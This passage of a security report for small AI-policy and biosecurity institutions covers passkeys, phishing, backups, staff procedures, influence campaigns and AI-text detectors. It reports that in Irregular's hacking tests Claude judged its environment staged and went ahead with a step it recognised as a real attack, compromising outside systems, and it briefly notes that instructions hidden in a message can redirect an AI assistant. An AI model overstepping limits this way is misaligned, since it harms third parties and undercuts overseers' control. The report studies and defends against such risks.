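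In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that states have reason to build autonomous AI weapons that attack electricity, fuel and water supplies. If the builders lost control, the software could keep copying itself and attacking, because it needs no ammunition or fuel. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such a weapon, and they thought it was still a problem to combine the necessary parts into a reliable system.

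Gooen's argument is a good reason to doubt that a general rise in hacking would end civilisation. It does not address the indirect route, in which an attack does little economic damage but stops an institution from preventing something worse. If hackers steal a weapons inspectorate's files and use them to discredit a correct finding, the direct cost may be only a few hundred thousand dollars in repairs and legal fees, which is too little to notice in estimates of the economic cost of cybercrime.

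His reasons for optimism also apply only partly to these institutions. A charity benefits when Microsoft or Apple fixes its software, but it does not have trillions of dollars to protect or the security budget of a company that does. Better software also does not prevent false accusations against the charity.

### What would change the estimate

A confidential survey of breaches at these institutions would narrow the estimate of P the most. If investigators thoroughly searched the systems of 50 institutions and found no serious breach in the past year, each institution's yearly chance of a serious breach would probably be below 6 percent, using the usual rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of cases. Five breaches would suggest about 10 percent. Evidence of the same intruder at several institutions would matter more than either result, because it would make a coordinated attack much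 more plausible.

Researchers could learn about L by following an institution after an attack and comparing it with similar ones that were not attacked, checking whether staff left, partners stopped sharing information and governments still acted on its findings. A quick recovery would support doubts that these attacks raise the risk of a catastrophe substantially. Proof that a forged document had changed a treaty vote, or that an intruder had altered a safety test before a model's release, would be strong evidence that they do.

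Forecasters could help estimate R by judging the chance of a catastrophe with and without a particular institution, for example if the main AI evaluators stopped work for a year. Their answers would still be guesses, but it would be useful to know if they disagreed widely, because doubling R doubles the model's result. If a leak or forgery targeted delegates in the final days of the biological weapons conference due by 2027, that would be a sign that attackers had learned to time their attacks.

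## How can a small institution protect its accounts, files and staff?

A small institution can block the easiest attacks, and should start by protecting its email logins, because anyone who gets into an email account can read years of private messages and often reset the passwords of the owner's other accounts. Mascellino reports that TA419, the group that posed as AI policy figures in 2026, targeted experts' Microsoft 365 accounts. Such an account usually holds a person's files and calendar as well as their email.

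### How a passkey defeats a fake sign-in page

A passkey is a login credential tied to the genuine website, which a fake site cannot use. It consists of a pair of linked keys, which are very long numbers. The user's phone, computer or USB security key holds the private key and can sign data with it. The website holds the public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. Trail of Bits' *The cryptography behind passkeys* (2025) explains how a login works:

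1. The website sends the browser a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device that holds the passkey, together with the address of the site the user is really visiting.
3. The device looks for a passkey created for that address. If it finds one, it asks the user to confirm with a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge, and the browser sends the signature to the website.
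5. The website checks the signature against the public key and lets the user in.

A fake site fails at step 3. The browser takes the address from the connection itself, so the false address displayed on TA419's page has no effect. The device finds no passkey for the fake site and signs nothing, so the attackers have nothing to relay to Microsoft. Unlike a one-time code, a passkey protects even a user who doesn't notice that the page is fake.

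The best evidence from real attacks is old. Google's *New research* (2019), a year-long study with two American universities, measured how often extra login checks stopped attackers.

| Extra check | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security keys only | Not reported | No user fell for targeted phishing |

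The result fits the way the technology works, though people who use only security keys may be more careful than others, and Google sells such keys. The figures for codes and prompts are probably too high today, because kits that relay both are now easy to get. In April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began recommending passkeys wherever a service supports them. NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* concludes that a fake site can defeat every older second step, including app codes and approval prompts.

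Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that a second login step can block over 99 percent of attacks on accounts. This is less reassuring for people whom spies may target, because spies may use rarer methods. According to an NCSC paper quoted by Authsignal, a company that sells login software, 97 percent of attacks on accounts involve guessing passwords or trying stolen ones, and only 0.24 percent use adversary-in-the-middle pages. A defence that stopped everything except those pages would block 99.76 percent of attacks, but not those of TA419, which uses such pages.

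An angry individual, not just a state, could afford a targeted attack. In 2019 Google found criminals offering to break into a single account for about $750, and some kept trying for more than a month.

### The gaps that remain

The easiest way around a passkey is to persuade the user not to use it. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) describes a fake page that reports an error with the passkey and asks for the password instead. This works whenever the account still accepts a password. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) examined the 100,000 most popular websites and found that most of those with passkeys also offered passwords.

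An institution therefore has to turn off weaker login methods as well as add passkeys. Administrators of Google Workspace, Google's office software, can check who has a passkey and allow only physical security keys, according to TechRadar's *Google Workspace is hitting back against the most prolific methods*. Many smaller websites don't support passkeys but let users sign in through a Google or Microsoft account, so the security on that account protects their logins too. However, a user who loses that account also loses the others. For sites that offer neither option, the NCSC's *Leave passwords in the past* advises a password manager and a second login step.

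Apart from such fallbacks, every attack that Berladskyy and Aßmuth examined needed either malicious software on the victim's device or an attacker close by. One of these attacks requires the attacker to be within Bluetooth range while the victim uses a fake page. Russian officers parked beside a weapons inspectorate might be able to do that, but few attackers would make that effort to target a small charity.

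Malicious software is the more likely problem. Malwarebytes' *Google’s synchronized passkeys can be stolen in ‘Pass‑ta‑key’ attacks* (2026) describes research in which software on an infected Windows computer took over accounts protected by passkeys that Google copies between a user's devices. In the worst version, the software extracted the master key, which let an attacker use all the copied passkeys elsewhere, even after losing access to the computer. A separate USB security key prevents this attack because the private key never leaves it. But malicious software can still steal the session cookie after the user logs in, whatever kind of passkey they used.

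Someone who steals a phone normally needs the owner's PIN or fingerprint to use its passkeys. The bigger risk is that the owner gets locked out. In one Google experiment, 38 percent of users did not have their phone with them when asked to prove who they were. Each person should therefore register two security keys and keep one somewhere safe.

Account recovery needs the same care as the login. An attacker who cannot get past the passkey may call the office manager, pose as a colleague with a lost phone and ask for a reset. The manager should agree only after seeing the colleague in person or calling them on a number already on file.

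### Files and systems

Keeping less data limits what an intruder can steal. If a group deletes routine messages after two years, someone who breaks in during its tenth year gets two years of careless remarks instead of ten. The group must exempt research data and anything the law requires it to keep, and it must stop deleting relevant files once someone requests them. Deleting requested files would look even worse than the University of East Anglia's resistance to such requests.

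A few files, such as a biosecurity group's list of gaps in a country's defences, deserve separate storage. The group can keep them on an encrypted computer that never goes online, or at least in an account that only two or three people can open. A stolen login then exposes only ordinary work. Someone with access could still copy the list or talk about it.

AI tools can undo this separation. An assistant connected to someone's email and files can usually read whatever that person can, and an attacker can hide instructions to the assistant in a message. TechRepublic advises organisations to list every AI tool connected to their data, cut each tool's access to the minimum, log its actions and require a person's approval for sensitive ones. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) also recommends reducing "oversharing". A forgotten folder that all staff can open may cause no trouble until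 an assistant searches it and quotes from it.

Installing updates quickly stops attacks on flaws that the software's maker has already fixed. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed how cheaply AI can exploit such flaws, so waiting a month to restart a browser is riskier than it used to be. Small groups should turn on automatic updates and replace devices that no longer receive them. Updates don't protect against flaws that only the attacker knows about, or against convincing lies.

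Backups stop ransomware and accidents from destroying files permanently. At least one copy should be offline or in a separate account, because an intruder can encrypt or delete any copy that a stolen login can reach. Someone has to restore a few files from that copy every few months to check that it works. Paying a ransom is no substitute for a backup, because an amateur like the JadePuffer attacker may be unable to restore the files. Backups do not help against a thief who wants to publish the files.

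An evaluator also needs to know if someone has altered a file of test results. A computer can calculate a "hash" of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one digit. If a second person stores the hash somewhere else when the test ends, anyone can later check whether the file is still the same. The hash cannot show whether the results were recorded honestly.

### Staff procedures

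Passkeys would not have stopped TA415, which tried to open a hidden connection to the victim's computer. Staff have to catch that kind of attack by checking who is writing to them. The group posed as Representative John Moolenaar in emails and asked for comments on draft sanctions legislation, a request congressional committees often make. *Chinese Cyber Actors Impersonate House Committee Chair* (Desai, Mariotti and colleagues, 2025) recommends a one-page procedure for such requests, with a list of phone numbers checked in advance.

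The confirmation has to go through a second channel that the attacker did not supply. Calling the number in the suspicious email may reach the attacker's accomplice. A video call is no safer if the attacker arranged it, as the fraud at Arup showed. The employee should hang up and call back on a known number.

The same habit protects money. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes one automated campaign of business email fraud, in which criminals typically pose as a manager or supplier. It reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Attackers working at that speed aren't choosing victims by size, so a small charity can expect such emails too. Two people should approve every large payment, and one of them should phone the supplier before changing its bank details. The second approver must check independently, because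 otherwise the fraudster only has to convince the first.

New hires and contractors get access without breaking in. North Korean workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at hundreds of American companies. An employer can check identity documents, meet the person and call referees on numbers it has found itself. It should give newcomers only the access their work requires and close their accounts on the day they leave. The checks should be the same for everyone. Singling out applicants from one country would drive away honest researchers, and an intelligence service could get around it by sending someone with a different passport.

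Even careful groups need a plan for the first day after a breach. In *Maybe there's only one passkey?*, Daffalla, Myers and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people to secure an account after a simulated attacker had used a stolen password to add a passkey. Participants had to remove the passkey, change the password and end the attacker's sessions. Nobody did all three without help, although everyone had a degree and 14 had technical degrees. Some thought a new password was enough, and many relied on Google's Security Checkup, which did not cover passkeys.

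The plan should therefore list those steps for each important service. It should also include instructions for staff to use a clean device, save the suspicious messages and login records before deleting anything, and look for rules that forward email to a stranger. It should list who is in charge, who calls the lawyer and who warns partners, with their phone numbers on paper in case email is unsafe. Desai and colleagues also recommend rehearsing the plan, which might take a small team an hour a year.

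Harassed staff need practical help quickly. A colleague can read the abusive messages for them, save the evidence and report threats to the police. The institution can pay for a service that removes home addresses from people-search websites, and for a few nights in a hotel if someone publishes an address. It should offer time off without making the person give up the project, since forcing them off it would achieve the harasser's aim.

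### Shared defences

A warning from another institution can make up for a lack of experts. Suppose five groups receive versions of the same false invitation, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of recognising it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. If that group warns the others the same day, most of them may hear about it before they reply to the invitation. Public reports such as Proofpoint's on TA419 usually come out too late to prevent those replies.

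A small institution can start by sharing details of phishing messages with a private list of trusted contacts at similar groups. The NGO-ISAC, an information-sharing network for non-profits, does this on a larger scale in the United States. Members can share the sender's address, the link and the cover story without revealing whether anyone fell for the message, which removes some of the embarrassment that keeps victims quiet.

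Several free services exist for people at higher risk:

- Google's Advanced Protection Program requires a passkey or security key and limits which other software can read the user's email and files. Google recommends it for journalists, activists and political campaign teams, among others.
- Microsoft launched AccountGuard in 2018 to warn eligible political groups, think tanks and non-profits when state hackers target their accounts.
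- The NCSC's Early Warning service tells British organisations about signs of an attack on their networks.
- Access Now, an international digital rights group, runs a helpline for journalists, activists and other civil society groups. In April 2026 it exposed a hack-for-hire campaign against two Egyptian journalists.

Not every risk-reduction institution will qualify for all of these. A university biosecurity laboratory, for instance, may not count as civil society. Demand is also high. Kriesel reports in *Digital security for dangerous times* that the helpline has become critical for groups facing both funding cuts and more sophisticated attacks. A group should find out whom it can call before an attack happens.

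Funders could fill some of the gap by paying for security separately from research. Ten small groups that share a specialist costing $200,000 a year would pay $20,000 each. Zabel and Muehlhauser's worry about a funder learning its grantees' weaknesses still applies. To address it, the funder could pay for the specialist but let the grantees choose one who reports only to them.

### Can small institutions use AI to defend themselves?

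AI is good at finding flaws in software, and in 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its best model for that work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that on 7 April Anthropic gave large technology and security firms a preview of Claude Mythos so they could strengthen their defences. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software had priority. Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

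Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (June 2026) reported the first wider release of a Mythos model. The public versions, named Claude Fable, have safeguards that block or limit risky work. The current restricted model, Mythos 5.2, uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 percent on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, compared with 78.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. Security teams can apply for access through a verification programme.

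A small institution could afford Mythos 5.2, which costs $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) it reads and $40 per million it writes. A review that read five million tokens and wrote half a million would cost $60. But a policy group with no security team might struggle to pass the vetting, and would need someone to judge the results. It could also lose access for political reasons. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 temporarily because of American export controls, and then restored it for a set of US organisations.

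Most policy groups have little reason to apply, because they write little software and can install their suppliers' security updates. An evaluator that builds its own testing tools has more to gain, and the public models can already do much of the checking. Any institution can also ask an ordinary assistant to explain a security setting or draft a breach plan, neither of which requires access to the archive.

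### What security costs in openness

Restricting a document also keeps out people who might have spotted a mistake in it. If each reader has a 10 percent chance of noticing a serious error, 20 readers will catch it 88 percent of the time and three readers only 27 percent. For most research, losing those readers matters more than the risk of theft. A group that treats every draft as secret will make more mistakes, move more slowly and lose collaborators who don't want the trouble.

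This is a good argument against restricting too much, but it does not apply to all security measures. A passkey takes no longer to use than a password and a code, and it doesn't shut out collaborators. Checking an unusual request takes a few minutes. The main burden comes from rules about who may read what, so a group should save those for the few files whose theft could do serious harm and publish or share the rest as usual. Good storage can also make more research possible, because a group that can keep dangerous notes safe has less reason to avoid a subject for fear of leaks.

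### A ten-person policy group with $5,000

Suppose a group that advises governments on AI has ten staff, no security expert and $5,000 to spend in the first year. The prices and times below are rough assumptions.

| Order | What the group does | Cost | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives everyone two security keys and a password manager, and turns off weaker logins | $1,100 | 2 days |
| 2 | Requires two people to approve large payments, and a call to a known number for unusual requests | $0 | Half a day |
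| 3 | Closes old file-sharing links, limits AI tools and turns on automatic updates | $0 | 2 days |
| 4 | Sets up a separate backup and restores files from it | $800 | 1 day |
| 5 | Writes and rehearses a plan for the first day after a breach | $0 | 2 days |
| 6 | Hires a specialist for two days to check all of this | $2,000 | 1 day |
| | Keeps the rest for emergencies, including help for harassed staff | $1,100 | |

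Logins come first because hackers are known to have targeted those of AI policy experts, and one stolen account can expose the whole group's conversations. The director, the administrator and whoever makes payments should get their keys on the first day. The payment rules come next because they are free and fraud affects organisations of every size. The specialist comes last so that the group doesn't pay for simple tasks staff can do themselves, such as turning on automatic updates.

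The work takes 8.5 staff days. In the earlier example of an institution facing a 20 percent chance of a serious attack, it would take 44 days to cancel out the benefit. The work would stop most amateurs and many professionals, but not an intelligence service that made the institution a priority. Trying to keep out such a service would use up the budget, so the institution should instead assume that a determined state might read its email, and should keep its most sensitive discussions off email.

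If a biosecurity group with the same budget has a list of weaknesses in a country's defences, it should instead start by moving the list offline. That takes an afternoon, and if the list were stolen, no backup or breach plan could undo the theft.

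## How can an institution answer a covert campaign without dismissing honest critics?

An institution under attack can mistake sockpuppets for worried citizens and argue patiently with them, or it can accuse real citizens of being sockpuppets. The second mistake is usually worse, because the people it insults will remember it. To avoid both, the institution needs a test that does not depend on how unpleasant the message is.

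### A test for covert campaigns

| Question | Evidence that counts | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Is someone hiding who is behind the message? | An invented author, a stolen photograph, an undisclosed payment | The critic is obscure or new |
| Are apparently independent speakers working together? | A shared script, tracking codes, one operator running several accounts | Many people make the same complaint in the same week |
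| Do the speakers know that a claim is false? | Doctored documents, private messages admitting the lie | A mistake, an exaggeration or an unfair inference |

A campaign is an influence operation if its participants coordinate and hide who they are, and a claim is disinformation if the person making it knows it is false. Hostility toward the institution is not evidence of either. An employee who reports misconduct anonymously is not running an influence operation, because she coordinates with nobody. Neither is a coalition of 20 groups that coordinates openly.

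Using AI is not evidence of a covert campaign. Effort, an investigative news site, uses AI to search legal and financial records that no reporter would have time to read. Its founder, Brian Chau, says in Infinite Loops' *How AI is Reinventing Investigative Journalism* that the site also publishes searches that found nothing.

Institutions have to apply the test to their own side too. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, accuses effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to give money and time where they will do the most good, and it has close ties to AI safety. Groups that share funders and a goal may well coordinate, but their coordination is covert only if they conceal it. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes the more serious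 charge that AI safety advocates built a fake grassroots movement on the American right. Proof that the organisers hid their sponsors from the people they recruited would support that charge, but the size of the sponsors' budget would not.

### Effort's article about Irregular

On 14 September 2026 Effort published *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals*, an attack on Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers. The article has no personal byline, but it appeared under Effort's name, and Effort's founder is publicly known. It is very hostile and accuses Irregular and Anthropic of promoting "a literally apocalyptic ideology". There is no public evidence that it had a hidden sponsor or that Effort knew any of it to be false, so it counts as open criticism under the test.

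Its central claim is largely right. OpenAI confirms that its models had internet access because of a mistake in Irregular's test environment, after they had been told they had none. The name of a fictional target also matched a real web domain. The Israeli business site CTech reports that the exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database, and that Irregular's engineers chose the name by mistake. The news site Semafor reports that models from all three companies compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. However, the headline could mislead readers about the break-in at Hugging Face, which was a separate incident.

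The article's argument about blame is weaker. Effort writes that "exactly zero percent of the agents went 'rogue'", on the grounds that Claude stopped hacking real systems once Anthropic told it not to. The excerpt Effort reproduces from Anthropic's assessment supports the narrower claim that one model, Mythos 5, stopped using its original method, uploading a malicious software package, when Anthropic reran part of the test under changed conditions.

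Claude's reasoning in the original incident also counts against Effort's conclusion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Claude recognised that the step would be a real attack, and "not okay", if it took place on the real internet. Claude then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead. The testers deserve much of the blame, because they left the internet connection open and did not say which systems were off limits. But an evaluator also wants to know whether a model will stop without being told, and in these runs it did not.

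Effort also claims that foundations connected to Anthropic paid a "swarm of AI Safety influencers" to distract the public. The claim links to an article about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a public grants database, shows that the centre has received about $26 million, 89 percent of it from Coefficient Giving. The centre pays the salaries of reporters it places at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Readers may reasonably worry about that arrangement, but it does not show that anyone told a reporter to protect Irregular.

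Irregular does not seem to have answered Effort publicly. Its post *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published a month earlier, traced all the disclosures to one test scenario, which the company had fixed before the first disclosure on 30 July. CyberScoop noted that this post was unsigned. Effort's article was too, so a missing byline is poor evidence of a covert campaign. A good reply to Effort would admit the open connection and the missing instructions before disputing the "zero percent" claim.

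Some hostile criticism is useful. In early September, Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, wrote to Anthropic about the incidents. He asked when staff had to report incidents to the company's leaders, what the company still did not know, and whether it would commit to safeguards against a recurrence. Evaluators need answers to the same questions.

### The attack on the "AI safety blob"

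A week after Effort's article, the Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against online censorship, published a broader attack credited to its staff. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that people who once sought to police social media now want to control AI in the name of safety. This article also passes the test for open criticism.

One of its main examples is Aviv Ovadya, who the article says "lobbied for censorship" of Donald Trump on Facebook. By the foundation's own account, his 2021 submission to Facebook's Oversight Board set out alternatives to either banning Trump or restoring his account, such as delaying his posts for seven days. People can reasonably call such limits censorship, but the word doesn't convey that they were milder than the ban then in force. In 2023 Ovadya joined a committee advising OpenAI on applications for ten grants of $100,000.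 His work in both fields doesn't show that he controls what chatbots may say.

The foundation also objects that the head of METR, the AI evaluator, has argued for open borders, and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the American government. Neither point bears on whether METR's tests are accurate. The article makes a better argument when it says that investors in AI companies also support the organisations that assess those companies. An evaluator should answer that argument by listing its funders and letting outsiders check its results.

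David Sacks described effective altruist organisations as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and a White House memo accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, responded to the wider criticism in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He said that some of the movement's ideas were strange enough for people to misread them honestly, called the scrutiny a chance to open up, and pointed out that global health had long received much more of the movement's money than AI. He treated critics as people who could change their minds. But he cited attendance at the movement's own conference as evidence that it was recovering, which is a poor measure of what doubters think.

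### Warning people beforehand

An institution that expects an attack can warn people about the method in advance, for example by telling delegates that someone may circulate altered emails before a vote. Psychologists call this inoculation. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, tested it on about 2,000 Americans. Learning that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming raised participants' estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. Participants who also saw a misleading petition lost the whole gain. Those who saw the petition but also received a short general warning kept 6.5 points, and those who received a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition kept about 13.

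The effects are smaller outside a survey. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos shown as YouTube advertisements and found that, within a day, viewers were about 5 percent better at recognising manipulation techniques. Warnings can also make people distrust true stories. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed tests of educational games and found that players mostly became more suspicious of all news. A warning should therefore describe a particular manipulation technique, because a general one such as "Expect smears from our enemies" would teach supporters to ignore honest critics.

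### Correcting false claims and exposing campaigns

The evidence for corrections is stronger. Porter and Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Britain, Nigeria and South Africa (*The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, 2021). The fact-checks reduced false belief by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while the false claims had raised it by less than 0.07. Many of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

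Institutions often stay silent for fear that repeating a false claim will spread it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested this on 1,718 people in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020). A week after reading corrections of claims that were new to them, participants believed the claims no more than people who had never heard of them. The fear is exaggerated for people who read the whole correction, but many people see only a headline. Suppose a false story has reached 300 people and the institution corrects it in front of 50,000. If 1 percent of them remember only the accusation and believe it, that is 500 people, more than saw the original story. For a story that small, a short page on the institution's website is enough, and the institution can direct reporters to it if they ask.

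Exposing the people behind a campaign can stop it. Johnston's evidence against Acutus led at least one customer to leave. The institution should correct false claims before exposing who is behind them, because a claim made under a false identity can still be true. If fake accounts complain about a real safety failure, the institution still has to fix it. There seem to be no good trials of how exposure changes the beliefs of people who have already seen a campaign.

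### What platforms and governments can do

Platforms can remove fake accounts, and an institution can help by reporting them with evidence of coordination. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari et al., 2024) examined the removal of about 70,000 accounts after the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Users then shared fewer links to unreliable sites, including remaining users who had followed the removed accounts. But the attack itself also changed what people posted, so it is hard to say how much of the drop the removals caused. Operators can also replace removed accounts with new ones.

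A camera or editing program can attach a cryptographically signed record to a file, often called provenance, that shows who made the file and how it was later changed. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested such records on 595 people. The records made participants doubt deceptive images, but an incomplete or invalid record sometimes made them doubt honest ones too. An institution can sign its own reports so that journalists can spot a forged one, but a signature does not stop anyone from putting a false caption on a genuine photograph.

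UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) reports that the researchers who warned about AI swarms in *Science* want platforms to verify accounts more strictly, watch for coordination in real time and reduce the money that fake engagement earns. Nobody has tested these proposals at scale. Requiring proof that a person is behind each account would make it harder for one operator to run a thousand personas. It would not stop paid influencers, who are real people, and it could expose whistleblowers unless the system kept their names secret. Kevin Leyton-Brown, one of the researchers, expects people to trust unknown voices less, which would help celebrities and hurt grassroots campaigns.

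Disclosure laws make sponsors identify themselves, but this helps only if readers notice the label. In *Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016), fewer than 8 percent of 242 people shown an advertisement that looked like a news article recognised it as advertising. A prominent label in plain words works better than a small notice at the bottom of the page. These laws mostly affect sponsors who fear fines, so they do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

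### Why AI-text detectors accuse so many real people

Suppose a health agency receives 10,000 messages about a new rule, and 1 percent of them are fake. It runs them all through a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 2 percent of real messages.

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 100 | 90 |
| Real | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 288 |

Only 31 percent of the flagged messages are fake. If the agency threw out every flagged message, it would silence 198 real people to stop 90 fakes. Real messages so outnumber fake ones that even a detector with a small error rate wrongly flags more messages than it correctly flags.

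Even a better detector can wrongly flag many real messages when few messages are fake. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the best detector it tested wrongly flagged almost no human writing, at least in longer passages. But if the error rate in the example fell from 2 to 0.5 percent, the agency would still flag about 50 real messages, or more than a third of all the messages it flagged. A detector is much more useful once other evidence has narrowed the search. If half of the messages were fake, the original detector would flag 4,500 fakes and 100 real messages, so 98 percent of the flagged messages would be fake.

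A detector also looks for AI writing, which is not the same as deception. A worried parent may use ChatGPT to tidy a sincere letter, while a paid propagandist may write without AI. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of essays by people learning English as AI-written. Detectors have improved since, but an international agency should still never dismiss a message because of a detector's score alone.

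A false accusation can damage trust for years. Hamilton 68, a website launched in 2017 by a project of the German Marshall Fund, tracked about 600 Twitter accounts that it linked to Russian influence but did not name. Twitter employees later identified the accounts and found that many belonged to ordinary Americans. The site's makers said that journalists had wrongly described all the accounts as bots. In 2026 the Foundation for Freedom Online was still using the affair against Ovadya because he had once been a fellow of the fund.

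### Is Anthropic tracking activists?

An institution that watches for threats can end up monitoring lawful critics. In September 2026, Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI, and was trying to predict incidents. Common Dreams spread the story under a stronger headline, *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026).

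Boguslaw's evidence included a podcast in which Anthropic security staff described taking an executive into a hotel by a service entrance after a contractor, Samdesk, gave them an hour's notice that a protest had been moved forward. One of them said the goal was "predictive and preventative" work against threats. A job advertisement listed activism among the things to "identify, assess, track, and investigate". Anthropic had also told *The Wall Street Journal* that it tracked "concerning behavior over time" through a "person-of-interest process". Anthropic reported one man to the police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". He later said he had been joking. Anthropic refused to show the police his messages.

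Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw, so its job advertisements are the closest thing to its own account. *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* describes a team that protects the company's "people, facilities, and operations" and tracks global threats including terrorism, crime and activism. It also mentions a separate team that assesses individuals and groups who may pose a risk to staff. An earlier advertisement, for someone to monitor social media and other open sources for threats, listed the company's "reputation" among the things to protect.

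Anthropic's statements therefore confirm that it monitors activism as a possible threat, but they don't show that it has a system for tracking people because of their opinions. "Pre-crime" is the reporters' term, not Anthropic's. Moving an executive away from a protest doesn't interfere with anyone's rights, and a company has good reason to report someone who claims to have a rifle and a target. The reference to reputation is more worrying, because lawful criticism can damage a company's reputation without endangering anyone.

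Even limited monitoring can discourage people from protesting if they don't know what the institution records. An institution can reduce this effect by publishing its monitoring rules. It might record the time and place of a protest but not who attended, and open a file on a person only after a specific threat. It should delete the file when the threat has passed. Staff looking for sockpuppets should study how accounts behave, such as whether they post the same text within seconds of one another, rather than their owners' politics.

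### What to prepare before an attack

Publishing a list of funders, with amounts and conditions, makes it harder to present the money as secret. It does not prevent criticism, since the Tarbell Center's funders were public and critics attacked them anyway. But the argument is then about whether the money affects the work, and the institution can answer that by explaining who makes its decisions. More such arguments are likely. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was paying for coverage of AI, and readers will want to know who chooses the stories.

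An institution should also publish its mistakes before an opponent finds them, and correct its figures openly. Anthropic first disclosed three incidents in Irregular's tests and raised the number to four in September. Such a correction is briefly embarrassing, but if a leak had revealed the fourth incident, people would have suspected that Anthropic was hiding more.

Outsiders can check whether some leaked emails have been altered, because many mail servers sign outgoing messages with a system called DKIM. Anyone who has the original email file can check the signature against a public key, and the check fails if someone has changed a signed part of the message. In 2016, security researchers used these signatures to confirm that some of the emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman were genuine. The method does not work on screenshots, which thieves also publish.

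To show that a screenshot has been altered, the institution needs a trusted copy of the original. It can hash each important message and regularly deposit the hashes with an outside law firm or university. If an altered screenshot appears, an independent examiner can compare it with the archived message, and the earlier hash proves that the institution has not rewritten that message since the leak. Each message needs its own hash because a single hash for the whole archive would stop matching as soon as the institution deleted any old mail. The examiner can then publish only the disputed conversation. With this arrangement, the European Medicines Agency could have let reporters check its claim about the leaked vaccine emails.
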